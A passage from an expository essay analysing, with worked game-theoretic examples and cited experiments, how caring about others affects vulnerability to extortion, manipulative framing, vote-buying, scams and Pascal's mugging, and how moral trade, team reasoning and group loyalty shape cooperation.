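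Small weights don't protect a target when the extorter can harm everyone with one low-cost act. If poisoning a reservoir that serves all thousand people costs the extorter 2, the second target has as much to lose as the first. A cause is also vulnerable when it depends on one object. A conservationist who cares about a thousand scattered woods has little to fear from an arsonist, but one with the same total concern for a single forest might pay a lot. People can rarely choose what they care about to avoid such threats, although someone designing an agent might spread its concern thinly or give it a harmless substitute goal for extorters to threaten instead.

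### Refusing by rule

A rule of never paying, adopted in advance, can also protect potential hostages, but only if it prevents enough threats to make up for those that extorters carry out. Suppose a family without the rule would receive a threat in 10% of years and pay 6 each time, an average of 0.6 a year. If the family counts the harm to the hostage as a loss of 20, the rule is worthwhile only if it reduces threats to less than 3% of years. If it counts the harm as 60, threats must fall below 1%. In general, the frequency of threats must fall to less than D/(α·L) of what it was, where D is the payment demanded and α·L is the harm as the family counts it. The more a family cares about the hostage, the larger the share of threats the rule must prevent, unless extorters would have demanded proportionally more from that family.

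Like a selfish target with a policy of refusal, the family needs something that binds it to the rule, such as a penalty for paying. Baumann gives the example of a target who announces publicly that she will never give in and would lose credibility if she did. If losing credibility is as bad for her as losing 10, paying a ransom of 6 leaves her 16 worse off. She would then refuse if her stake in the hostage is worth less than 16, but a parent whose stake is 60 would still pay.

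Extorters can also commit to carrying out their threats, and a target who knows of such a commitment does better to give in. Baumann finds no obvious winner even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. Being better at prediction may be a disadvantage, because the other side can commit first and count on the better predictor to foresee this and give in. If each side commits before learning that the other has, the extorter carries out its threat, and most of the harm falls on a hostage who had no say in either commitment.

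## Manipulative framing and offers that divide a group

An extorter changes what happens to a target who refuses. Manipulative framing changes a target's choice by describing the consequences of her options differently, without changing them. A bribe does change the consequences, so a target who accepts one may be choosing correctly by her own values. A lie changes only what the target believes about the consequences. Broader concern could protect someone against one of these methods and expose her to another.

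### Losses and ransom notes

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. In its simplest form, a gain of x is worth x and a loss of x is worth −λx, with λ above 1. Someone with λ = 1.5 is indifferent to a coin toss that would win her 6 or lose her 4, and would turn it down if the possible loss were 5.

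Suppose criminals have encrypted files worth 10 to her and want D to unlock them. If their note tells her that she can get her files back by paying, she may think of the files as already gone. Recovering them is then a gain and the ransom is a loss, so she pays if

10 > λ·D

which puts her limit at 6.67. If the note tells her that she will lose her files forever unless she pays, she may think of them as still hers. Both the files and the ransom are now losses, so λ cancels out and she will pay up to 10. A demand of 8 succeeds with one wording and fails with the other, although the criminals would do exactly the same things in both cases.

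Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also expect a note about the sure loss of the files to bring in more money, but for a slightly different reason. People tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses, a pattern known as the reflection effect. Paying a ransom is a gamble because the criminals may not restore the files (they put the recovery rate for Cryptolocker, an early ransomware family, at about 65%). A victim who sees refusal as a certain loss should find this gamble more attractive.

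They argue this from general psychology and did not test it on ransom notes. Their campus survey fits the argument, since people would pay £276 on average to recover their files but wanted £547 as compensation for losing them. The gap could also arise because people often understate what they would pay in such surveys.

### Are people less loss-averse for others?

If people weigh other people's losses less emotionally than their own, an agent with broad interests might be harder to sway with this kind of wording. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013), a large random sample of Danes chose between gambles for real money. They took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but the same risk when nobody could lose anything. The published version treats loss aversion as an emotional bias that weakens when somebody else will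 bear the loss. The eight studies in *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (2012) also suggest that people are less loss averse when deciding for others, in choices about gambling, status and things that involve no risk.

Füllbrunn and Luhan point out that the Danish result comes from a particular model of people's utility, and that simpler tests on the same data show no significant difference in loss aversion. A team led by Ferdinand Vieider could reproduce the result only with that model.

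Füllbrunn and Luhan therefore measured loss aversion more directly. They offered students in the Netherlands and Germany six gambles, each with a prize of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7, and asked which ones they would accept. Some students decided for themselves, some for a stranger, and some for both at once:

| Who bears the outcome | Median λ |
|---|---|
| The decider | 1.5 |
| A stranger | 1.2 |
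| The decider and a stranger | 1.5 |

Loss aversion was significantly lower only when the decider had nothing at stake. The sums were also small. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) found in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that some evidence of loss aversion at low stakes comes from features of the task, such as presenting losses in increasing order.

The largest body of evidence concerns risk-taking, which is related to loss aversion but not the same thing. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They measured the difference between decisions for others and for oneself in standard deviations (g), where a positive number means more risk for others:

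| Kind of decision | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Relationships | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Financial, only losses possible | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Financial, gains and losses possible | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 |

The last two rows matter most here. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between choices for oneself and for others in gambles that mix gains with losses, so there is no sign that people are less loss-averse for others. When every option involved a loss, people gambled less for others than for themselves. That suggests a somewhat weaker reflection effect, and so some protection against the ransom note, but it rests on 12 effect sizes and an interval that nearly reaches zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, found the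 same pattern for losses, but decisions for friends fell between those for oneself and those for strangers, so the protection may weaken as the decider cares more about the other person.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,337 Norwegian employees, including financial advisers and hospital managers. Participants chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. They saw the problem once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. The loss wording made people more willing to take the risk in all four experiments, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Whom they were deciding for made no significant difference in any of the experiments.

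Deciding for others is only a proxy for having broader interests, since a fund manager who invests a stranger's savings may care nothing about the stranger. Someone with broad interests bears her own losses and also minds those of others, perhaps with the same loss aversion (λ). The closest match in these experiments is the group of students who decided for themselves and a stranger together, and they were as loss-averse as those who decided for themselves alone. So there is no good evidence that broader concern makes people harder to manipulate through framing.

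Caring about others does give framing more ways to change a decision. In the earlier ransom example, an owner with α = 0.5 pays 6 to recover files worth 10, because her concern for later victims adds only 3 to the cost. If a campaign against ransoms described those victims so vividly that their losses seemed 1.5 times as large to her, her concern would add 4.5, raising the total to 10.5, and she would refuse. The campaign would have no effect on a selfish owner.

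### Buying a vote for almost nothing

A briber changes the incentives themselves, and can do so very cheaply when he faces a group. Suppose three people vote on a policy that would cost each of them 10 and that passes if at least two vote for it. The briber promises each voter 10.1 for a vote in favour if that vote is decisive, and 0.1 if it is not.

A selfish voter whose vote is decisive loses 10 from the policy and receives 10.1, so she gains by accepting. If her vote is not decisive, she receives 0.1 without affecting the result. All three voters therefore accept, whatever they expect the others to do, and the policy passes unanimously. No vote is decisive, because any one voter could have switched without changing the result, so the briber pays 0.3 for a policy that costs the voters 30. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes this scheme, in which an outsider who can reward decisive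 votes differently manipulates a committee at no cost.

Now suppose each voter has α = 1 and counts the policy's harm to the other two as her own:

| What the other two do | Selfish voter: accept, refuse | Voter with α = 1: accept, refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| One accepts | 0.1, 0 | −19.9, 0 |
| Both accept | −9.9, −10 | −29.9, −30 |

In the middle row her vote is decisive. The bribe covers her own loss but not the losses of the other 20 voters, so she refuses, as she would with any α above 0.005. In the bottom row the policy passes whatever she does, so she takes the 0.1. "All accept" is therefore still an equilibrium. Concern for others adds a better equilibrium, in which two voters refuse and the policy fails, but the voters' concern doesn't let them know which of the two equilibria they are in.

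The bad equilibrium is at least fragile. A voter with α = 1 gains 0.1 by accepting and loses 20 if her vote is decisive, so she should refuse once she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that exactly one of the others will accept. A selfish voter would still accept, however likely she thought this was.

The briber's scheme can also fail if voters care about one another's bribes as well as the harm. If one voter refuses while the other two accept, both of their votes become decisive, and the briber owes them 10.1 each. A voter who values that money on their behalf would refuse so that they receive it, and the outcome in which all accept would no longer be stable. The briber can avoid this by offering everyone a small flat sum for a vote in favour, whether or not it is decisive. Then, if all three expect the others to accept, a voter who refuses loses her own bribe without changing the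 policy or the others' bribes.

With flat bribes, however, the briber can no longer be sure of success. *Buying voters* (2024) analyses an example with three voters in which each one's loss from the policy is a private number between 0 and 1. Suppose every voter accepts a bribe of b if her loss is below some cutoff v. The other two then split with probability 2v(1 − v), and a voter whose loss is exactly v is indifferent if

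b = v·2v(1 − v)

The right-hand side is at most 8/27, about 0.30. For smaller bribes, there are two such equilibria, in which the policy may fail, as well as the one in which everybody accepts. For larger bribes, the only equilibrium is the one in which everybody accepts, so the briber can guarantee that the policy passes for slightly more than 0.89 in total. If all losses between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the committee's total loss from the policy averages 1.5.

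Extending this example to voters who care about each other shows how much concern is worth. A decisive vote in favour also costs the other two v + 1/2 on average, so the condition becomes

b = 2v(1 − v)·[v + α(v + 1/2)]

With α = 1, the largest value is about 0.82, and guaranteeing the result costs 2.46. This is nearly three times as much, and more than the policy's average harm. But "all accept" remains an equilibrium at any bribe above zero, so a briber who can persuade the voters that everyone else has already agreed can pay almost nothing.

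Other kinds of concern resist the bribe better. A Kantian asks what would happen if all three voted as she does. In the original scheme, the outcome is worth 0 if everyone refuses and −9.9 if everyone accepts, so refusing is dominant for any κ above 0.01. A voter who dislikes having voted for a harmful policy, whatever the result, also refuses if the dislike outweighs the bribe of 0.1. Dal Bó considers voters of this type, who care about their own votes as well as the decision. To bribe one whose dislike is worth 1, the briber must pay more than 1 even when her vote makes no difference.

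A secret ballot can protect even selfish voters. If the briber sees only whether the policy passed, he cannot reward individual votes. He has to promise each of the three voters more than 10 if it passes, and then pay them all. This protection is weaker if the totals are public, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

### Contracts that weaken those who refuse

A buyer can divide a group without a vote if each person who accepts makes refusal worse for the rest. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party who contracts with many others whose deals affect each other. When the offers are public, the inefficiency arises because each deal affects how other people would fare if they refused theirs.

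Suppose a mining company wants the land of three villagers. Each plot is worth 10 to its owner and 7 to the company, so the village would be better off without the mine. But whenever a villager sells and leaves, each one who stays loses 4 from noise and dust. The company offers one villager slightly more than 10, and she accepts. The next villager's land is now worth only 6 to him, so he accepts slightly more than 6, and the last accepts slightly more than 2. The company has paid about 18 for land that is worth 21 to it and was worth 30 to the villagers.

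If the villagers care about each other, the company must also pay the early sellers for the harm they would do to those who remain:

| Weight on each neighbour (α) | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

Above α = 0.25 the mine is no longer profitable. At α = 1 the company has to pay the full 30, so it would buy only if the land were worth more to it than to the village. These offers work whatever the villagers expect of each other. But if each villager is convinced the other two will sell, all three will accept slightly more than 2, even at α = 1, because staying behind alone helps nobody.

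Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, rule out this kind of coordination failure and still find that the group loses. In their model, people without a contract do better the more others also have none. The contracting party first makes good offers to several people at once, then approaches the rest one by one with much worse offers, close to the least that anyone without a contract could get. If it can return to people who have refused, they may be able to hold it off for a while, or for a long time if everyone is patient. But they must eventually give in, and they end up worse off than if everyone had stayed without a contract.

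Segal shows that the inefficiency disappears if the contracting party can make its dealings with each person depend on what the others tell it, and can threaten anyone who deviates with the harshest possible treatment. The villagers could still lose out. The efficient outcome is for the company to leave the land alone, but a company with that much control could extort payment from each villager for doing so, by threatening to buy out the neighbours of anyone who didn't pay. A villager left behind alone would lose 8, so the company could demand up to 8 from each.

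### When money hardens opposition

People who offer bribes assume that money makes a concession more attractive. This is always true in the formula for an agent with a cause, u = π + w·S, because a larger payment raises π without changing S. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), with about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. Participants read about a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession over land, the refugees' right of return or Jerusalem. Some read only this basic deal, others read a version that added money or another material benefit, and a third group read a version in which the enemy also made a symbolic sacrifice over something it held sacred.

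Among people who said that no benefit could ever justify the concession, adding the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition. The enemy's symbolic sacrifice reduced both, although it brought no material gain. The deal with money was materially at least as good as the deal without it, so no fixed w can explain why these people liked it less. They seem to have treated selling the concession as a further loss, like the bargainers who would break up a profitable partnership rather than accept a humiliating share.

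A 2010 survey of Iranians by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, found the same backfire for nuclear energy but not for nuclear weapons. Economic incentives to give up nuclear energy increased disapproval among the fairly small minority who treated it as a sacred value. All these participants were judging imaginary deals, so independent tests with real offers would be more convincing.

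A similar reaction occurred in a dispute that didn't involve war or religion. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added that the government would pay every resident a substantial sum each year, only 25% did. The payment may have weakened their sense of civic duty, but a large offer can also suggest that the site is dangerous, which could explain the drop even if the residents held nothing sacred.

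Where offers of money do backfire, the effect protects a cause from bribery, but it also blocks compromises that would have served the cause and lets outsiders interfere. A politician who wants peace talks to fail could publicly offer the other side a lot of money to give up something it holds sacred, knowing that the offer will insult its most committed members.

### Manipulation that works only on people who care

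Concern also exposes people to false claims that would leave a selfish person cold. Suppose a caller tells a woman that her grandson is in a foreign jail and needs 5 units of money at once. She thinks that he would suffer a loss of 40 without it, and she gives his losses a weight of 0.5. If p is the probability that the story is true, she pays if

p·0.5·40 > 5

or in other words if p is above 25%. An indifferent grandmother would hang up. The caller needs no hostage and no means of violence, which makes this much cheaper than kidnapping.

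He does need to stop her from checking. If she thinks the story is 30% likely to be true, paying at once is worth 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 to her. Spending 0.5 to phone her grandson first, and then paying only if he really is in jail, would be worth 0.3 × (20 − 5) − 0.5 = 4. Swindlers who use such stories therefore insist on urgency and secrecy. The relatives who care most have the most to gain from helping, and are also the most likely to feel that there is no time for a phone call.

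A liar can also exploit concern for later victims. In the ransom example, an owner with α = 0.8 refuses because paying would count as a loss of 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8, against 10 for losing her files. If the gang convinces her that it is about to disband, so that paying would do only 3 units of harm, paying counts as a loss of 8.4 and she gives in. The gang would have no reason to tell a selfish owner this lie, since she would pay anyway.

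Claims about vast stakes are the extreme case. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after an example that Yudkowsky devised in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks for 5 units of money and claims that it will save N people from a loss of 100 each. The target gives each of them a weight of only 0.01, so each counts as 1 unit, and she pays if

p·N > 5

If the stranger mentions a thousand people and she thinks the story has one chance in a thousand of being true, the left side is 1 and she refuses. If he mentions a million, and this makes her think the story is a hundred times less likely, the left side is 10 and she pays. Exaggerating helps him as long as the probability she assigns to his story falls by a smaller factor than his number rises. If she were selfish, he could promise or threaten only what one person can enjoy or lose. Spreading concern thinly makes a single hostage less valuable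 to an extorter, but it doesn't protect her here because the stranger can threaten any number of people.

She can defend herself by being sceptical at least in proportion to the size of the claim. She can also compare the stranger's request with other uses of the money. If 5 units given to a reliable charity would do good she values at 15, p·N has to exceed 15 as well. Or she can refuse to count stakes above some limit, but then she will also ignore a true warning about a very large disaster.

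Appeals to loyalty are harder to classify. A party treasurer who collects for a campaign that doesn't exist is lying, but one who describes an ordinary donation as a test of loyalty may not be lying about any consequence. He has changed which act counts as loyal, so a member who values her own loyalty now has more to lose by declining. This works best on members who are proud of their loyalty.

### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

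If a description can change what counts as loyal, it might also change how broadly people care. The best-known evidence for this is in *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. They had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma of several rounds for money. Half were told it was the Community Game and half the Wall Street Game, but the rules and payoffs were identical. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated in the Community Game and about a third in the Wall Street Game. The researchers had recruited students whom acquaintances considered especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these reputations predicted almost nothing. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots, the name also had a much larger effect than people who knew the players expected.

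The word "community" may raise α, or lead players to ask what the group should do. Or the name may change only what players expect from each other. An inequity-averse player with weights of 0.5 on being ahead and behind cooperates in the standard donation game (b = 3, c = 1) if she thinks the other player is at least 75% likely to cooperate. If the name raises her estimate from 60% to 80%, she switches to cooperating even though her weights have not changed. An altruist with α = 0.5 would cooperate under either name.

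Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Social framing effects: Preferences or beliefs?* (2012). They compared a Community Game with a Stock Market Game and again found more cooperation under the Community name when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when only one player had a choice to make or when the players moved in turn. If the name had made people care more, it should have mattered in those versions too. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) then found that social labels made no difference in dictator games, where one person divides the money and doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do.

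These results replicate the original effect but undermine the claim that a name can broaden concern. Stronger words may have more effect than a name. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo (2019) had people decide whether they or a stranger would get 50 cents, and varied the words for the two actions from "steal" to "donate". The words affected how many people gave up the money, even though the stranger had no choice to make and so expectations about cooperation played no part. How wrong or right other participants considered each word helped to explain the differences. A manipulator who wants someone to make a sacrifice may therefore be more successful by calling refusal theft or betrayal than by talking about community.

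## When concern stops at a group or a cause

Two people who care nothing about their own money can still face a prisoner's dilemma if they serve different causes. Suppose two advocates can each secure either 1 unit of funding for her own cause or 3 for the other's. The table shows what each cause receives, with the row advocate's cause first:

| | Other advocate helps the row advocate's cause | Other advocate helps her own cause |
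|---|---|---|
| **Row advocate helps the other's cause** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row advocate helps her own cause** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the standard donation game with 1 added to every payoff, and payoffs are counted in units for each cause. Whatever the other advocate does, an advocate's cause gets 1 unit more if she works for it, so both causes end up with 1 when they could have had 3. By the threshold for the one-shot game, the dilemma disappears only if each advocate values a unit for the other's cause at least a third as much as a unit for her own. Greater devotion to her own cause doesn't help, because she makes the same choice however much she would give up for it.

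### Parents who save fewer children

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) finds the same problem in ordinary morality, which tells people to put their own children, patients or fellow citizens ahead of strangers. He imagines two parents who are strangers and cannot communicate. Each has four children in mortal danger, and can save either one of her own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, whereas six would live, three from each family, if both saved the other's.

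Parfit had already made the argument in the article *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979). He calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone who follows it achieves the aims it gives them less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams 1989) summarises how he compares common-sense morality with two rivals, self-interest and consequentialism (the view that everyone should aim at the best outcome overall). All three are self-defeating in some way, but Parfit thinks that only common-sense morality thereby "fails in its own terms".

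Cases with many parents are far more common than cases with two. Suppose ten fishermen feed their families from a declining stock. If one limits his catch, his own family loses 1 and each of the other nine gains 0.3. Each father does better for his children by overfishing, yet every family would gain 1.7 if all ten limited their catch. Parfit proposes that each father should limit his catch if he believes that at least k of them will, where k is the smallest number of fathers who can do so and leave their own families better off than if nobody did. Here k is 5, since each of the five families gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. A father among the five could still get his family 1 more by overfishing, so love for his children won't make him follow the rule.

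Parfit objects that when all parents put their own children first, each parent's own children do worse. He doesn't think this objection assumes consequentialism, because the result is bad by each parent's own standards even if she doesn't care how well off everyone is in total. Someone might reply that parents ought to put their own children first however badly it turns out. Parfit answers that this assumes the point in dispute, and that our moral aims would be pointless tests of obedience if it didn't matter whether we achieved them.

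A more serious reply is that morality, like self-interest, only tells each person what to do, and each parent has done the best she could for her children. Parfit says that most accounts of morality rule out this reply because they treat morality as an answer to how we should all act. Even parents who reject those accounts would have a duty to their own children to promise to save each other's, if they could talk and each promise depended on the other's. This shows that parents should make the promise if they can, but it is less convincing as a reason to save the other's children when they can't talk. With only two parents, k is 2, so by Parfit's rule a parent should save the other's children only if she believes the other will save hers, and if she acts on that belief and is wrong, all four of her children die.

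Parfit doesn't want parents to love their children less, although he accepts that loving parents may be unable to follow his rule in the extreme case. He expects more of governments. Suppose paying a ransom benefits a government's own citizens by 4 now, but encourages kidnappings that later harm them by 3 and another country's citizens by 3. Paying leaves its own citizens 1 better off whatever the other government does. If both governments pay, each country's citizens end up 2 worse off than if neither had paid.

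### Trading with people who have other values

Advocates who can talk can escape the dilemma without changing their values. Each can promise to work for the other's cause, which raises both from 1 to 3. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduces this idea and defines it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". The definition includes two people who both believe in favouring one's own family, since they favour different families.

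In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which fights poverty, instead. Both can prefer this deal even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the opposing side. Each then expects that the other's donation would cancel half the effect of their own, leaving the equivalent of $500 for their side. Since the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam, it is worthwhile to each of them if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

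These deals require two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, which means trusting the other party to keep the deal. An advocate who secretly breaks her promise gains 1 for her cause, so the parties are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Ord suggests checking receipts, renewing the deal each year, or having both sides put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. If a broken promise has a 20% chance of being discovered, the deposit must be worth at least 5 units of funding to the advocate. Ord also points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputations were safe. A person with a strict rule against breaking promises is therefore a better trading partner than one who cares only about results.

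The other kind of trust is counterfactual. Each side must believe that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without a deal. If an advocate thinks there is a probability p that the other would have helped her cause anyway, her cause loses 1 from the deal and gains 3(1 − p) on average, so the deal helps it only if p is below 2/3. A contract can't solve this, since no court can observe what someone would otherwise have done.

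Counterfactual trust also separates moral trade from extortion. Rebecca is trading with Christopher if he would have supported gun control anyway, but he is extorting her if he took up the cause only so that he could offer to call off a donation. Ord doesn't discuss threats of this kind, but he worries that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so to get vegetarians to pay him to stop. He thinks this would not make matters worse overall, because people would stop offering such deals if they believed the offers did more harm than good. His argument is more convincing for causes than for families. A vegetarian who cares about all animals counts it as a loss when anyone starts eating meat to get paid, but a mother who pays to protect her own child may ignore the danger to other people's children.

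Many Americans say they would accept a moral trade. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) asked 2,244 people to imagine that they and a political opponent could each redirect $100 from opposing causes to a charity they both liked. About 86% accepted when the money would otherwise have gone to the two parties, and 73% when it would have gone to opposing sides on abortion. In a second study, during the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans accepted a similar deal to fund public parks.

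Strong partisans accepted less often than moderate ones (78% against 88%). Pelc's model has a simple explanation for this, though not quite the one in the paper. Suppose a partisan values a dollar for her own party at γ, a dollar for the other party at −γ, and a dollar for parks at 0.2. Without a deal, the two donations cancel out and her utility is 0. If both keep the deal, it is 200 × 0.2 = 40, whatever γ is. If only she keeps it, it is

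100 × 0.2 − 100γ

With γ = 0.5, she should accept if she thinks the other is at least 43% likely to keep the deal, but with γ = 1 that threshold rises to 67%. Strong partisans therefore have as much to gain as moderates but more to lose if the other side cheats. Distrust was also the most common specific concern in the first study, where about a quarter of participants chose it.

Since no real money was at stake, these figures probably overstate how many people would trade. RePledge, a website that planned to match real donations to the two parties in 2012, never carried out a trade. Ord suspects legal problems, and Pelc blames a lack of funds. Trades also become harder to arrange when people's opinions on most subjects follow party lines, because opponents then have fewer causes in common. The 2025 draft found no significant sign that an imagined trade made people more tolerant of the other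 party, but a later abstract, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may reduce polarisation.

### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning is a way for people to coordinate without the agreement that moral trade needs. Someone who reasons as an individual asks "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the group, and does her part in it. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory separately, and the philosopher Natalie Gold later worked on it with Sugden.

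Team reasoning differs from altruism most clearly in a game where the players have no conflict at all:

| | Other plays High | Other plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players want to play High together, but altruism doesn't help them escape the worse equilibrium, just as it didn't with the good and bad norms in the one-shot coordination game. A positive α multiplies every payoff by 1 + α, so a player should still choose High only if she thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to do so. A team reasoner compares the four combinations, sees that both playing High is best for the pair, and plays High.

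A Kantian with a high enough κ also plays High. The two kinds of reasoning differ when the best plan gives people different jobs. Suppose Ann and Ben enter a car rally and need one driver and one navigator. They do best if Ann drives, less well if Ben drives, and can't compete if both choose the same job. If Ann asks "What if we both did what I do?", she finds that either job leads to failure. She finds the best plan, in which she drives and Ben navigates, by asking "What should we do?" instead. A Kantian could get the same answer by asking about a rule such as "the better driver drives", but then the rule serves as a team plan.

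If only one player reasons as a team member, she may do badly. In the game above, she plays High while a partner who expects Low plays Low, and both get nothing. In the donation game, she cooperates with a selfish player, who takes 3 while she loses 1. Sugden's answer is that people should do their part only if they have reason to be confident that the others will do theirs. Bacharach instead has team reasoners choose the plan that works best given the chance that some players will not follow it. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability ω and otherwise plays Low. If team reasoners play High, each player gets on average

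2ω² + (1 − ω)²

If they play Low, everyone gets 1. High is the better plan only if ω is above 2/3.

Theories of team reasoning explain why most people find High the obvious choice, but there are simpler explanations. For example, an individual who expects the other player to choose at random should also play High, since an even chance of 2 is better than an even chance of 1. In *Of Human Bonding*, Thalos and Andreou (2009) argue more broadly that bonds between people can turn a group into an agent in its own right, so cooperation need not come from altruism or self-interest.

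Team reasoning solves the parents' problem if both families count as "we", and the ransom problem if all potential victims count as "we". It can't by itself determine how large "we" should be. A kidnapping gang can also reason as a team, and two teams can face a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

### Helping one's own group or hurting the other

Groups generally compete more than individuals do. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in games that, like the prisoner's dilemma, mix common and conflicting interests. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when participants could communicate freely, and when group members decided jointly instead of separately. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when the opponent always cooperated or chose freely.

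Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to greater fear of other groups and greater greed towards them. The result for reciprocating opponents fits this, since a group facing such an opponent has less reason to fear exploitation and less to gain from defecting. But a member who defects in a prisoner's dilemma helps his own group and hurts the other at once, so his choice can't show whether he wanted to help or to hurt.

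Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates the two motives. Two groups of three people play, and each player receives ten tokens. The table shows what one token brings to each person:

| Use of the token | Player | Each fellow member | Each member of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to the harmless pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to the harmful pool | 1 | 1 | −1 |

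A player who gives away a token loses 1 and her two fellow group members gain 1 each, so she should give if her weight on each of them is above 1/2. Her choice of pool depends only on how she feels about the other group, with any goodwill favouring the harmless pool and any spite the harmful one.

Players gave almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to it, but no more to the harmful one. So people in these groups would sacrifice for each other without wanting to hurt outsiders. Group loyalty can still do harm, though. In a war over land or a contest for a single prize, there is no harmless pool, so even someone who wants only to help her side has to hurt the other.

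The groups in that experiment had no history. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) repeated it with football fans and supporters of political parties. Their participants were also generally reluctant to harm the other group, except when moral differences divided the two. But when participants could help their own group and outsiders at the same time, those in more hostile groups refused more often to help the outsiders.

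Favouring one's own group is also common outside such contests. When Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people in 42 countries play prisoner's dilemmas with partners of different nationalities, people generally cooperated more with their compatriots. A newer American experiment by Alexander Cappelen, Varun Gauri and Bertil Tungodden suggests that working together can itself narrow concern (described in Urban 2025, *Publication in JEBO*). They had more than 6,000 workers work either alone or together, and asked 1,015 other people whether to move money from lucky workers to unlucky ones. Cooperation created a sense of duty towards unlucky partners, but not towards outsiders.

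### Loyalty as bargaining power

Group loyalty can benefit a group's members even if it never leads to a fight. Chiu and Zhong's *Decline of Class* (2011) models groups that produce more together than apart, and whose members enjoy working with others from their own group. The groups divide the gains by the Shapley value, a rule that gives each group the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the groups could join.

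Suppose two groups of ten people each produce 20 when they work separately and 100 in total when they work together. Without group loyalty, each group gets 50. If each member of the first group gets pleasure worth 2 from working only with fellow members, but only 1 when half of her colleagues are outsiders, the first group loses pleasure worth 10 by joining the second. The Shapley value splits this loss equally between the groups, so the first gets 55 in money and the second gets 45. The agent who worried about a polluted village also got a larger share because the deal harmed something she valued.

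More loyalty brings a group more money, up to a point. If the pleasure of working only with fellow members is worth 12 to each person, the first group gets 80 and the second gets 20, which is no more than it could produce alone. Above 12, the groups do better working separately, and they lose the additional output they would have produced together.

If the second group becomes equally loyal, the effects cancel and each gets 50 again. Chiu and Zhong leave out the cost of building loyalty through schools, ceremonies or propaganda. If raising loyalty from 0 to 2 costs a group 2, each group gains 3 in money by doing it, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each ends up with 48 instead of 50. In money terms, this is another prisoner's dilemma, though the members may still enjoy their loyalty.

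### Concern within a group and oppression of outsiders

When concern stops at a group's border, its members can also exploit outsiders who are less selective. Suppose half of a population belongs to group A and half to group B, and people meet at random to play the standard donation game. Each group can help everyone or only its own members. The average payoffs per meeting are these, with A's first:

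| | B helps everyone | B helps only its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps everyone** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A helps only its own** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Selfish people would get payoffs of 0, and cooperation within each group has raised these to 1. But the groups now face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Kaushik Basu's *The Moral Basis of Prosperity and Oppression* (2010) also studies prisoner's dilemmas between people who meet at random. It treats the ability to cooperate as a basic human trait, and shows how part of a society can use it either to do better for itself or to exploit the rest.

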